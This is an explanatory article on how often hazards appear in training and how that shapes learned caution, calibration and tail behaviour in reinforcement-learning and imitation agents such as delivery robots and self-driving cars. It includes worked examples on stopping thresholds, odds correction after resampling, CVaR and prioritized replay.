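# How the frequency of hazards in training shapes learned caution

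## What hazard frequency and learned caution mean

Learned caution is a trained agent's readiness to give up some reward to avoid a possible loss. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action, such as a driverless car or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Engineers write some of an agent's caution by hand, as fixed rules. The rest comes from training and depends partly on how often hazards appeared there. Hazards are usually rare in real use. They may be even rarer in training, or far more common because engineers added them. This mismatch can change how readily the agent stops or refuses, how accurately it estimates risk, and how it behaves in the worst cases.

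### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot on the pavement at a junction can cross now or wait. Such robots are already common. Starship's *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 3,000 robots making over 125,000 road crossings a day. The company's customer help page, *What can we help you with?*, says, "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." This rule doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to make the robot wait, so a robot that learns has to get that threshold from training.

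The robot's *policy* is its way of choosing actions: given the sensor readings, cross or wait, or a probability for each. A textbook by Bista (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the other basic terms. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action. Suppose the robot receives 1 for a completed delivery, loses 0.01 for each second of waiting and loses 1,000 if a car hits it. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

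G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A *value estimate* is a prediction of the return that will follow from a situation, or from one action taken in it. The robot waits when its value estimate for waiting is higher than its estimate for crossing. Since a collision costs so much here, the comparison turns on the probability of a collision, and the rewards fix the exact probability at which waiting becomes the better choice.

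A policy can come from *imitation learning*, in which the learner copies demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, needs no reward and adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to whatever the expert did in each recorded situation. Radwan, Winterhalter and colleagues (2017) did something similar in *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?*. They stood a robot at three crossings in Freiburg, recorded the traffic with radar and lasers, and cut the recordings into about 1,270 five-second blocks. People labelled each block as safe or unsafe to cross, and a classifier learned to reproduce the labels. It therefore learned human caution, which varies because some people cross in the same situation where others wait for the next gap.

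In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that brought high returns, without being told the right answer. A collision penalty can therefore affect its value estimates only after it has met a collision, real or simulated. An imitator, by contrast, has few examples of how to recover from trouble, because its teachers were mostly good at avoiding it.

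Many reinforcement learners also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences. Each entry holds a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. The learner trains repeatedly on samples from the buffer, so how often it trains on hazardous experiences depends on what the buffer contains and how the learner samples from it.

### The two hazard rates

A *hazard* is a situation in which some available action leads to a large loss. For a robot waiting at a junction, an approaching car creates a hazard whether or not the robot sets off. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly all driving, since a car can almost always steer into a wall, so researchers use narrower definitions. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) marked a stretch of driving recorded by Waymo's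 driverless cars as positive if a planner under development caused a collision or near-miss when it drove that stretch in simulation.

The *natural hazard rate* is the share of situations in real use that are hazards. On the roads it is low. In about half of a random sample of their recordings, Bronstein and colleagues found that the Waymo car was the only moving road user. Another quarter included other traffic, but not necessarily close enough to matter. Fatal crashes are much rarer. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives a rate of roughly one per hundred million miles for human drivers. Hazard rates can be measured per mile, per ten seconds or per junction, and the figures are comparable only when they use the same unit.

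The *training hazard rate* is the share of the learner's training situations that are hazards, after any resampling. It can differ from the natural rate in three ways.

Designers can change how often hazards appear in training by resampling the data. Bronstein and colleagues trained a model to predict how difficult a stretch of driving is, using 5,600 positive examples and 80,000 negative ones, so positives made up about 6.5% of the set. Positives were vastly rarer in the original data, but the researchers had discarded all but a small fraction of the negatives. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a game-playing agent with a "fear model", a separate network that predicts whether catastrophe is close. The researchers drew 50% of the fear model's training examples from states just before a catastrophe,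 while the network that estimated the agent's values kept training from an ordinary replay buffer. The two networks therefore trained at different hazard rates, and quoting a single rate for the agent could mislead.

The designers of a simulation choose how often a robot meets hazards in training. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a robot to move among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in an arena three metres square, or 1.2 to 1.8 people per square metre. Their motivating example is a hospital corridor that is nearly empty at night and holds up to 2 people per square metre at a shift change, but the robot never trained in a nearly empty corridor. Six of the ten earlier methods in their comparison had been tested at no more than 0.1 people per square metre. None of these densities was derived from counts on a particular street. Designers can also leave a hazard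 out entirely. The robot in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021) had no training in crossing roads, and a human supervisor took over at each crossing.

**A competent agent avoids danger and so stops collecting examples of it.** Bista notes that an agent's actions influence the data it later learns from. As the junction robot gets better at keeping clear of cars, close calls drop out of its recent experience, although the street is as dangerous as before. Lipton and colleagues described how a neural network that keeps training can then drift back towards the actions that caused catastrophes, because once the catastrophes have left the replay buffer, nothing in the data keeps the value estimates for those actions low. A learner that keeps a separate table entry for every situation does not have this problem, because new experience in other situations doesn't change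 the old entries.

Avoidance can also preserve the opposite error, the belief that an option is worse than it is. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analysed this "hot stove effect", in which a learner that avoids an option after bad results rarely finds out that it was better than it looked. In his example, the payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive and only once more if it is not. The expected value of its final average is −0.14, and about 59% of such learners underestimate the option. Bad early results have more influence on the final average because fewer later results are averaged with them. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but a robot that has had two bad results at a harmless junction may be slow to collect more.

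Denrell's learner keeps every observation and tends to be too cautious, while the learner that Lipton and colleagues studied loses its old observations and tends to be reckless. To predict whether an agent that now seldom meets hazards will be too cautious or reckless, we therefore also need to know which observations it has retained.

### Measuring caution

*Caution* is how readily a policy gives up reward to avoid a possible loss, by stopping, slowing, asking or refusing. The simplest measure is a stop rate or, for a language model, a refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues recorded a freezing rate, the fraction of time steps in which the robot moved below a low speed threshold. Bronstein and colleagues used a route progress ratio, the distance the planner covered along its route divided by the distance the expert covered.

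These figures measure how cautious the policy is, but not whether its caution was justified. A *false alarm* is a cautious action taken when there was no hazard. When a language model refuses a harmless request, this is usually called *over-refusal*. A *missed hazard* is a hazard in which the policy acts as if nothing were wrong. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless situations that lead to a false alarm, and the missed-hazard rate is the fraction of hazards that the policy misses.

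Radwan and colleagues reported both kinds of error slightly differently. They tested their best classifier at a zebra crossing that was not in its training data. Of the blocks it classed as safe, 98.6% were safe by the human labels, and it correctly classed 82.8% of all the safe blocks. A robot that followed it would have waited needlessly in about 17% of the safe blocks. The 98.6% also depends on the test site, because the same classifier would score lower at a junction with more hazards. Radwan and colleagues considered an unsafe crossing the worse error, but they warned that a very conservative robot could end up in a deadlock, unable to cross. The classifier also treated slowing cars as a threat, which they traced to training data with too few cases of drivers slowing down to let a pedestrian cross. Caution can evidently depend on how often the training data includes harmless situations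 that resemble hazards, as well as on how often it includes hazards.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and how often the loss occurs. One can measure it by checking, for example, whether the loss followed on about 1% of the occasions when the agent predicted a risk of about 1%. Resampling can badly distort calibration. Bronstein and colleagues deliberately left their difficulty scores uncalibrated because fitting them to such a low true rate was numerically unstable. The scores average about 0.16 per ten-second stretch over the whole training set, which, read as a probability, would imply a collision or near-miss roughly once a minute. The researchers only needed to rank stretches of driving from easy to hard, and the scores were good enough for that. An agent that weighs a risk against a reward also needs accurate probabilities. Liu and Feng point out that overestimating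 the probability of dangerous behaviour by other road users makes a car too conservative, and that underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

*Tail behaviour* is what a policy does in its rarest and worst outcomes, which an average can hide. Suppose one robot loses 1 unit on every trip, and another loses nothing on 99 trips and 100 units on the hundredth. Both lose an average of 1 unit per trip. The worst-percentile loss, which is the average over the worst 1% of trips, is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second. Bronstein and colleagues used something similar to this measure, a test set of 10,000 stretches with difficulty scores in the top 1%. The set includes only situations that look hard beforehand, so it would miss a disaster on a road that looked easy.

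### Skilled and timid policies

A robot that never leaves the pavement has no accidents with cars, so it would rank alongside the best robot in the fleet if judged only by its accident rate.

| | Usually completes its trips | Often stalls |
|---|---|---|
| **Few accidents** | Skilled: waits for cars and crosses in the gaps | Timid: waits through the gaps as well |
| **Many accidents** | Reckless: crosses whether or not a car is coming | Unskilled: waits through gaps, then sets off in front of a car |

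The accident rate distinguishes the rows of the table but not the columns. If a reckless policy has fewer accidents after engineers raise the hazard rate in training, it may have become skilled or merely timid.

Combined scores can have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a low rate of collision-free success might mean that the robot seldom arrives, or that it arrives after collisions. The benchmark therefore divides collision-free successes by all successes. But a robot that finishes only 10 of 100 tasks, all without a collision, scores 1.0 on this ratio, while one that finishes all 100 with collisions in five of them scores 0.95. The ratio is informative only alongside the plain success rate.

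Zhang and colleagues counted collisions, freezing and collision-free arrivals separately. With 21 pedestrians in the arena, ORCA, a planner that calculates safe velocities geometrically and involves no learning, reached its goal without a collision in 74.8% of episodes. One of the learned policies in the comparison also scored 74.8%. That figure doesn't show how either of them failed, but the separate counts show that ORCA was good at avoiding collisions and froze more as the crowd thickened. The new policy that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 86.4% and was frozen less than 1% of the time.

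When ORCA stops in a dense crowd, the stop may be timidity or the only safe option left. Another policy got through crowds of the same density, so many of those crowds were probably *solvable hazards*, meaning that at least one available course of action would survive them.

ORCA is not trained, so its freezing cannot come from training, but learned planners freeze too. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, reports that planners trained by reinforcement learning often halt in crowds because they rate most nearby actions as risky. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of this to large collision penalties. Penalty size could therefore also explain excessive caution, so a study of hazard frequency has to hold it fixed.

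### What the kinds of evidence can show

*Theory* can establish the direction of an effect under stated assumptions. Denrell, for example, proved that if a learner samples more after a good start, averages come out too low for any distribution of payoffs. Such a proof does not give the size of the effect in a large neural network or show that the network meets the assumptions.

A *controlled experiment*, which changes only the hazard rate in training, is the most direct way to show that frequency caused a change in behaviour. Repetition matters because training involves chance. Bronstein and colleagues, for example, trained each version of their planner from ten random starting points. Most such experiments take place in simulation, which contains only the hazards that somebody recorded or thought to include.

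*Rare-event estimation* measures how often a finished policy fails, without changing the policy. Plain simulation can miss failures altogether. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ordinary random simulation found no failures in a commercial self-driving truck system, while methods that search for failures found some. Finding failures does not establish how often they would occur in normal use. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, which ranks driving software, for adding up failures from routine and critical tests without relating the mix to real-world frequencies. Testers can correct for this by weighting each result by how often its situation occurs naturally. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how they do this to estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision,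 and adds that such tests provide no guarantees, since they need not cover every scenario. The tests also don't show how the policy came to behave as it does.

*Observation of deployed systems* is the only one of these methods that directly studies behavior at the natural hazard rate. Waymo (2026) reported that, over more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This record is strong evidence that the cars belong in the upper row of the table. However, crash counts do not include the times a car stopped unnecessarily. They also reflect a fleet's sensors, maps and hand-written rules as much as its training data, so they cannot by themselves link the result to how often the cars met hazards in training.

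## Theory: how the training hazard rate sets the stopping threshold and the predicted risk

Let p be the probability that a situation is a hazard, given everything the robot can sense. Suppose that crossing in a hazard costs L, that crossing in a safe situation costs nothing, and that stopping costs c whether or not a car was coming. Crossing then has an expected cost of pL, so the robot should stop when pL is greater than c. Dividing by L gives the *stopping threshold*:

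stop when p > c/L

If the penalty is 1 for a stop and 1,000 for a loss, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A robot that follows this rule accepts up to 999 needless stops for each hazard it avoids. How often hazards occur affects the decision to stop only through p, the predicted risk, and doesn't change the threshold.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general threshold for any choice between two actions and gave an example in which it changes with the stakes. A bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the sum, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, even though some of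 the large payments it refuses are probably legitimate. An agent whose stakes vary in this way can't rely on one fixed threshold.

### How resampling shifts the predicted odds

The *odds* of a hazard are p/(1 − p), the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

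The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence in a hazard divided by the probability of seeing it in a safe situation. Before any evidence, the odds depend only on the hazard rate. If the natural rate is π, they are π/(1 − π). A learner that trains at a different rate τ starts from τ/(1 − τ) instead. As long as resampling has changed only the number of hazards and not what they look like, the likelihood ratio stays the same. The learner's odds are then too high or too low by the same factor in every situation:

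k = [τ/(1 − τ)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

Because k is a constant, resampling leaves the ranking of situations from safest to most dangerous unchanged. The correction is to divide the predicted odds by k. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the equivalent formula for a predicted probability q:

p = q(π/τ) ÷ [q(π/τ) + (1 − q)(1 − π)/(1 − τ)]

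Engineers can apply this to a finished model without retraining it. They can also prevent the shift during training with importance weights.

The shift also affects a reinforcement learner, even if it never calculates a probability. If several situations look alike to the learner, its value estimate for crossing is roughly the average return over all of them. When hazards make up a fraction q of those training examples, they contribute about −1,000q to the estimate, so doubling their share doubles the estimated loss from hazards.

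The correction depends on how the designers chose the extra examples. Saerens and colleagues assume that the designers chose by class alone, taking extra hazards at random from all those available. Suppose engineers instead add more junctions at dusk and keep the natural mix of hazards and safe cases among them. The probability of a hazard given dusk stays the same, so a robot that can recognise dusk and learn to treat it separately needs no correction. Bronstein and colleagues selected driving data by predicted difficulty, which fits neither case, so one constant would probably not correct a risk estimate learned from their selection.

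### An alarm at the junction

Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is a hazard, and the penalty is 1 for stopping and 1,000 for a loss. The robot's only evidence is an alarm, which fires in 90% of hazards and in 1% of safe situations. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 when the alarm fires and about 0.1 when it is silent. The natural odds are 1 to 9,999, so the true risk is about 0.9% after an alarm and 0.001% without one. The stopping threshold is 0.1%, so the robot should stop when the alarm fires and go when it doesn't.

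In 10,000 decisions, this policy stops about 101 times, and 100 of those stops are false alarms. It also misses a tenth of a hazard on average, which adds a loss of 100 and brings the total loss to about 201. The total would be 1,000 for never stopping and 10,000 for always stopping.

Now suppose that the learner trains at some other hazard rate and applies the same threshold to its uncorrected predictions.

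| Training hazard rate | Predicted risk after an alarm | Predicted risk without an alarm | Resulting policy | Cost per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.00001% | Never stops | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (natural) | 0.9% | 0.001% | Stops on alarms | 201 |
| 1 in 200 | 31% | 0.05% | Stops on alarms | 201 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.1% | Always stops | 10,000 |

At a training rate of 10%, k is 1,111, and the predicted risk is eleven times the threshold even when the alarm is silent. The robot becomes so cautious that it never crosses, which is the only reason it never has a collision.

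**The predicted risk becomes wrong before the actions do.** Any training hazard rate between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 102 leads to the right actions. Near the top of that range, the learner puts the risk after an alarm at almost 50%, which is more than fifty times too high, but it acts exactly as a well-calibrated learner would, so a test of its actions alone would not detect the error.

The error begins to affect the robot's behavior when a collision becomes more costly. Suppose a collision now costs 5,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.02%. A calibrated robot still crosses when the alarm is silent, because the true risk is 0.001%. The robot that trained at 1 in 200 predicts 0.05%, so it stops every time. Its predictions were just as wrong before, but they fell on the same side of the old threshold as the true risks.

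The range of harmless training rates is wide here because the alarm is either on or off, and the odds after an alarm are 891 times the odds without one. The training odds can vary by the same factor before one of the two predictions crosses the threshold. With a sensor that had many gradations, the range would be much narrower. Some situations would have a true risk just below 1 in 1,000, and the robot would begin stopping in those as soon as the training rate rose slightly above the natural rate. How much its behaviour changed would depend on how many situations were close to the threshold.

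Multiplying the odds by k changes the robot's choices in the same way as making the loss about k times larger. A robot that trains at 10% hazards behaves as if the loss from a collision were 1.1 million. Many classifiers simply choose the more probable class, which amounts to a threshold of one half. Elkan shows how to use the equivalence to change that threshold. Multiplying the number of safe examples by 1/999 makes such a classifier act on a threshold of 1 in 1,000. This leaves about ten safe examples for each hazard, a training rate of roughly 9%. So a rate near 10% suits a learner that stops when a hazard is more likely than not. It is far too high for a learner that also compares a loss of 1,000 with a stopping cost of 1, because that learner counts the loss from a collision twice.

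### The shift in trained models

Much of the evidence on this shift comes from medicine, where a rare disease or death takes the place of the hazard. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated patients with event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. They raised the event rate in the training data to 50% in three ways: discarding patients without the event, duplicating patients with it, or creating new ones by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). They then fitted logistic regression, a simple model that adds up evidence on the log-odds scale.

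Their main measure was the *calibration intercept*, the constant that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high. Under the odds rule, the intercept after balancing should equal −ln k, which is −4.6, −2.2 and −0.85 for the three event rates. The median intercepts after balancing were −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, or lower. Without balancing, they were close to zero. Balancing also did not improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk.

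Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also compared balancing the data with moving the threshold, using data on ovarian tumours, about a fifth of them malignant. A model trained on the original data, with a threshold of 50%, caught about 30% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the benign tumours. Balancing the data raised the share of cancers caught to around 70% and lowered the share of benign tumours cleared to around 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19% had a similar effect without distorting the risk estimates.

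The same pattern appears in real data with more complex models. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing barely changed how well the models ranked patients, but it generally made their probabilities less accurate. For example, one neural network predicted diabetes from survey answers in a dataset where 13.9% of people had the disease. Its calibration intercept was −0.09 with the original data, −1.71 with data balanced by duplication and −1.83 with data balanced by discarding. The odds rule gives a shift of about −1.8.

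Some of the other models departed from the rule, depending on how the researchers balanced the data. One was a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, that predicted death in intensive care within 48 hours. The rule gives a shift of about −3.0 for this model. Discarding survivors moved the intercept from −0.05 to −3.16, but duplicating deaths moved it only to −0.91. A flexible model may already fit the rare cases closely, in which case extra copies would have less effect than the formula implies.

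Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, found a similar exception among six algorithms. In most of their simulations with imbalanced data, balancing led to overestimated risk. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often stayed well calibrated when the researchers duplicated the rare cases, but the same combination overestimated risk in a case study of intensive-care patients. Adding a constant to the log-odds afterwards removed the average error, but some models' predictions were still too extreme, which a constant shift can't correct.

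The analytic correction can also fail when some training cases are synthetic. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied it to gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE, which creates new rare-class cases by interpolating between existing ones. The correction did not reduce the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, which was 0.090 before and 0.096 after. Liu hypothesizes that interpolation changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. The correction could fail in the same way for simulated hazards if they look different from real ones.

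Recalibration, which fits a new mapping from predicted to observed risk on held-out data, reduced Liu's gap to 0.026. But recalibration requires real examples of hazards. If hazards occur naturally in 1 in 10,000 situations, collecting a hundred of them means observing about a million situations.

Engineers may not know the natural rate either. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from new, unlabelled data. Their method starts from the training rate, corrects every prediction, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new rate, and repeats until the rate settles. They tested it on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of each class. When the true rate was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and the adjusted network classified 93.6% of cases correctly, up from 90.1%. An error of several percentage points is tolerable there, but an estimate that far off would be useless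 for hazards that occur once in 10,000 decisions.

### When later evidence can overturn the training rate

An agent with a memory can keep gathering evidence about how dangerous its surroundings are. The training hazard rate then acts as a *prior*, the agent's belief about the danger before it has observed those surroundings.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this idea through *meta-training*, in which an agent trains on many tasks and learns how to adapt to a new one. They trained small neural networks with memory on 14 families of simple tasks. In ten families the network predicted the next observation, and in the other four it chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used a new task drawn from a fixed distribution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal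 Bayesian agents that used the training distribution as their prior and updated it during each episode.

For the robot, this means the effect of a wrong training rate can wear off. Suppose one street in 100 is busy, but half the streets in training were. A car is approaching on 10% of looks at a busy street and 0.1% of looks at a quiet one. When the robot arrives at a new street, its odds that the street is busy are 99 times too high. Each look without a car multiplies those odds by about 0.9, so after 44 such looks they have fallen to the odds a correctly trained robot would have on arrival. The same looks would lower a correctly trained robot's odds by the same factor, so the ratio between the two robots' odds stays at 99. But as looks without a car accumulate, both robots' probabilities that the street is busy approach zero, and eventually both robots cross.

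For rarer hazards this takes much longer. If the two kinds of street had cars on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 looks, the robot would need about 5,100 looks without a car to make up the same factor of 99. An agent that must act after only a few observations will rely on something close to its training prior.

The agent must also keep receiving evidence while it is being cautious. A robot waiting at the kerb can still watch the traffic, but an agent that refuses a request may never find out whether it was harmless, which exposes the agent to Denrell's hot stove effect. Training must also have included different hazard rates, because an agent trained only on equally busy streets had no reason to learn to tell busy streets from quiet ones.

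Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks simple enough that the ideal behaviour could be calculated exactly. They caution that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may not find it. Their results support the comparison with a prior, so far as these simple tasks go, but don't establish that a large agent will unlearn a misleading hazard rate after deployment.

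An ideal Bayesian agent of this kind cares only about the average return. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, changed the training environment so that it worked against the agent. Their method draws several possible next states and favours those that the agent itself currently values least. In the mathematical version, the probability of each outcome is multiplied by e^(βV), where V is the agent's value estimate for that outcome and β is negative, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For small β, the agent then values an action at approximately

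average value + β × variance

Since β is negative, the agent gives up some average return to avoid variable outcomes. In the alarm example, where crossing leads to a loss of either 0 or 1,000, β multiplies the odds of the larger loss by e^(1,000|β|). Setting β to −0.007 would have about the same effect as training at 10% hazards. The agent's value estimates determine which outcomes become more common, whereas in ordinary oversampling the designer decides.

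Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to respond to unfamiliar situations. They first trained several networks on the same familiar tasks, then trained a further policy whose only input was those networks' value estimates. When the networks disagree, the situation is probably new. The policy learns to respond cautiously or boldly depending on whether disagreement was followed by low or high payoffs in training. An agent could therefore learn to be bold in unfamiliar situations because the ones it met in training usually turned out well.

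### Weighting the worst outcomes

Using *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is another way to make a policy more cautious. CVaR at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst-percentile loss used earlier to compare two robots is CVaR at α = 1%.

CVaR can also be written as a reweighting of the natural outcomes. Give each outcome a weight w of at least zero and at most 1/α, and require the weights to average 1. Then choose the weights that make the weighted average cost as high as possible:

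CVaR = the maximum of E[w × cost], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

The average is highest when the worst outcomes get the largest permitted weight, 1/α. Giving that weight to the worst fraction α of outcomes uses up the whole allowance, since α × 1/α = 1, so all other outcomes get zero. The result is the plain average over the worst fraction α. At α = 1%, no outcome can count for more than 100 times its natural share.

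In the alarm example, the worst 1% of 10,000 decisions is the worst 100. If the robot never stops, these include one loss of 1,000 on average, so CVaR is 10. If it stops on alarms, they include an expected loss of 100 from missed hazards and about 100 stops with a loss of 1 each, so CVaR is about 2. If it always stops, CVaR is 1. Always stopping therefore has the lowest CVaR, although its average loss is fifty times that of stopping on alarms. At α = 5%, the three CVaRs are 2, 0.4 and 1, so stopping on alarms is best again. A designer who chooses a very small α can therefore produce a timid robot without oversampling.

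Oversampling also reweights the data, but the designer picks which situations get extra weight, so a kind of hazard that the designer didn't think of gets none. CVaR instead weights whichever outcomes are worst under the current policy, and these change as the policy changes. Raising the hazard rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 by oversampling gives each hazard 1,000 times its natural weight, ten times the maximum that CVaR allows at α = 1%.

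However, CVaR can't give weight to a loss that never appears in the sample. With a natural rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 situations has about a 37% chance of containing no hazard. A designer may therefore need to oversample hazards even when CVaR is the objective. If the designer corrects for the oversampling before calculating CVaR, the agent can have accurate risk estimates and still be more cautious than the average loss would justify.

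### Where the theory stops

The odds rule has the most effect when the evidence is ambiguous. If an alarm fires in every hazard and never in a safe situation, the probability of a hazard is 1 when it fires and 0 when it is silent. Changing the training hazard rate does not affect these probabilities, as long as training includes both kinds of situation, because multiplying infinite or zero odds by k leaves them unchanged. A flexible network that can tell hazards from safe situations perfectly therefore need not change its actions, or even its predictions, when its designers change the hazard rate.

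A network can also separate its training examples perfectly but fail to do so in real use. Even logistic regression can do this when it has enough inputs and few examples. In one of the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, discarding patients left about 25 with the event and 25 without it, described by 24 variables. Standard logistic regression could often separate the two groups completely, and it failed to settle on a solution because more extreme probabilities kept improving the fit. This was the only case in which a constant correction did not repair the calibration intercept. A large network that has memorised its training set may also be overconfident on new hazards, and k does not give the size of that error.

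The formula also assumes that the learner has extracted all the useful evidence from its data. Elkan points out that some learners fail to do this when a class is rare. He argues that class balance usually has little effect on how a decision tree grows but a large effect on how it is pruned. If hazards are rare enough, a standard pruning method can reduce the tree to a single rule that classifies every situation as safe. No correction to the odds can restore the lost distinction, because the pruned tree gives the same prediction for every situation.

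## Theory: why rare hazards are learned slowly, and what replay and oversampling change

A learner can't learn much from hazards it seldom sees. A neural network that learns from a replay buffer adjusts its parameters on one small *batch* of stored experiences at a time, often 32. If 1 in 10,000 stored experiences is a hazard and the learner samples uniformly, only about one batch in 313 contains one.

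Suppose the robot with the alarm crosses every time while it is learning. It must learn that crossing after an alarm carries an average penalty of about 8.9, while stopping carries a penalty of 1. Most of those crossings bring no penalty and a few bring a penalty of 1,000, so the standard deviation for a single crossing is about 94. The robot needs about 560 crossings after an alarm before the standard error of its estimate falls to half the gap between 8.9 and 1. The alarm fires in only 1% of decisions, so this takes about 56,000 decisions and about five collisions.

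Before then, at 10,000 decisions, about 41% of robots like this one have never had a collision after an alarm, so they estimate the loss at zero and keep crossing. The others estimate it at about 15 on average, which is too high, and the two errors cancel across the whole group. Natural sampling is therefore unbiased, but it leaves many individual learners too bold until they have had a collision to learn from.

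### The curse of rarity

The "curse of rarity" that Liu and Feng describe is a general form of this problem. A network learns by following a *gradient*, the direction and size of the parameter change that would most improve its performance. The learner estimates the gradient by averaging over the examples in a batch. Suppose that a fraction π of the examples are hazards, whose gradients average h. The gradients of ordinary examples average zero but scatter around it with a standard deviation of s. In a batch of n examples, the hazards contribute a signal of πh, the noise is about s/√n, and so

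signal ÷ noise ≈ πh√n / s

If h equals s and hazards make up 1 in 10,000 examples, the signal matches the noise only when n reaches 100 million. If hazards become ten times rarer, the learner needs a hundred times as many examples.

Now suppose the learner sets the gradient of every ordinary example to zero. The average gradient stays the same, because the ordinary gradients cancelled out anyway, but most of the noise disappears. The signal then matches the noise after about 10,000 examples, which contain one hazard on average. Liu and Feng prove that this reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/π, assuming that the ordinary gradients cancel out and that squared gradients are on average as large in hazards as elsewhere.

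Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. Since they define rarity as the negative logarithm of the hazard rate, this only means that the factor is inversely proportional to the rate. Under their second assumption, the noise in the ordinary estimate hardly changes as hazards get rarer, while the signal shrinks. The 2022 version of their paper mentions this falling signal-to-noise ratio, which is the better description.

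The first assumption suits one of Liu and Feng's main examples, in which simulated drivers learn to provoke crashes with a car under test, because ordinary driving contains almost nothing that would help them learn this. It doesn't suit a robot that is learning how cautious to be, because the robot learns from ordinary situations that waiting delays it and crossing is usually safe. A robot that ignored those situations would have no reason ever to cross. Liu and Feng also warn against keeping only the crashes, because the learner needs near-misses to compare actions that avoided a crash with actions that led to one.

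The problem grows as a policy becomes safer, and ordinary rebalancing may not solve it. According to Liu and Feng, common examples in safety-critical perception tasks can outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

### Prioritized replay, step by step

A learner can get more from each hazard by replaying it more often. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) use the learner's prediction errors to choose what to replay.

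1. For each stored experience, the learner calculates the *temporal-difference error* δ. This is the reward it received, plus the discounted value estimate for the next situation, minus its value estimate for the action it took. The priority is the absolute size of δ plus a small constant that keeps it above zero. A new experience has no error yet, so it gets the highest priority so far.
2. The learner samples experience i with probability P(i) = (priority of i)^α ÷ (sum of all priorities^α). At α = 0 every experience is equally likely, and at α = 1 the probability is proportional to the priority.
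3. Each sampled experience gets an importance weight, w = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored experiences. At β = 0 there is no correction, and at β = 1 the weight fully undoes the uneven sampling.
4. The learner divides all the weights by the largest one, so that a weight can shrink an update but never enlarge it.
5. It updates the network in proportion to w × δ and stores the new error as the experience's priority.
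6. Over the course of training, β rises in a straight line from its starting value to 1. This is called *annealing*.

Schaul and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and a starting β of 0.4. They also tried a variant that sets each experience's priority by the rank of its error, which makes the priorities less sensitive to outliers.

Suppose the error on a hazard is 100 times the error on an ordinary experience. Since 100^0.6 is about 16, each hazard is about 16 times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary experience. Hazards then make up about 0.16% of the samples instead of 0.01%, and about one batch in 20 contains a hazard.

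The weights offset some of this. At β = 0.4, a hazard's weight is about a third of an ordinary experience's, so its expected influence on the network is about five times what it would be under uniform sampling. At β = 1, the weight is about one sixteenth, and the expected influence is exactly the same as under uniform sampling. The remaining benefit is that the influence is spread over sixteen small steps rather than one large one. Schaul and colleagues point out that large steps can disrupt a neural network, because the gradient is reliable only close to the current parameters.

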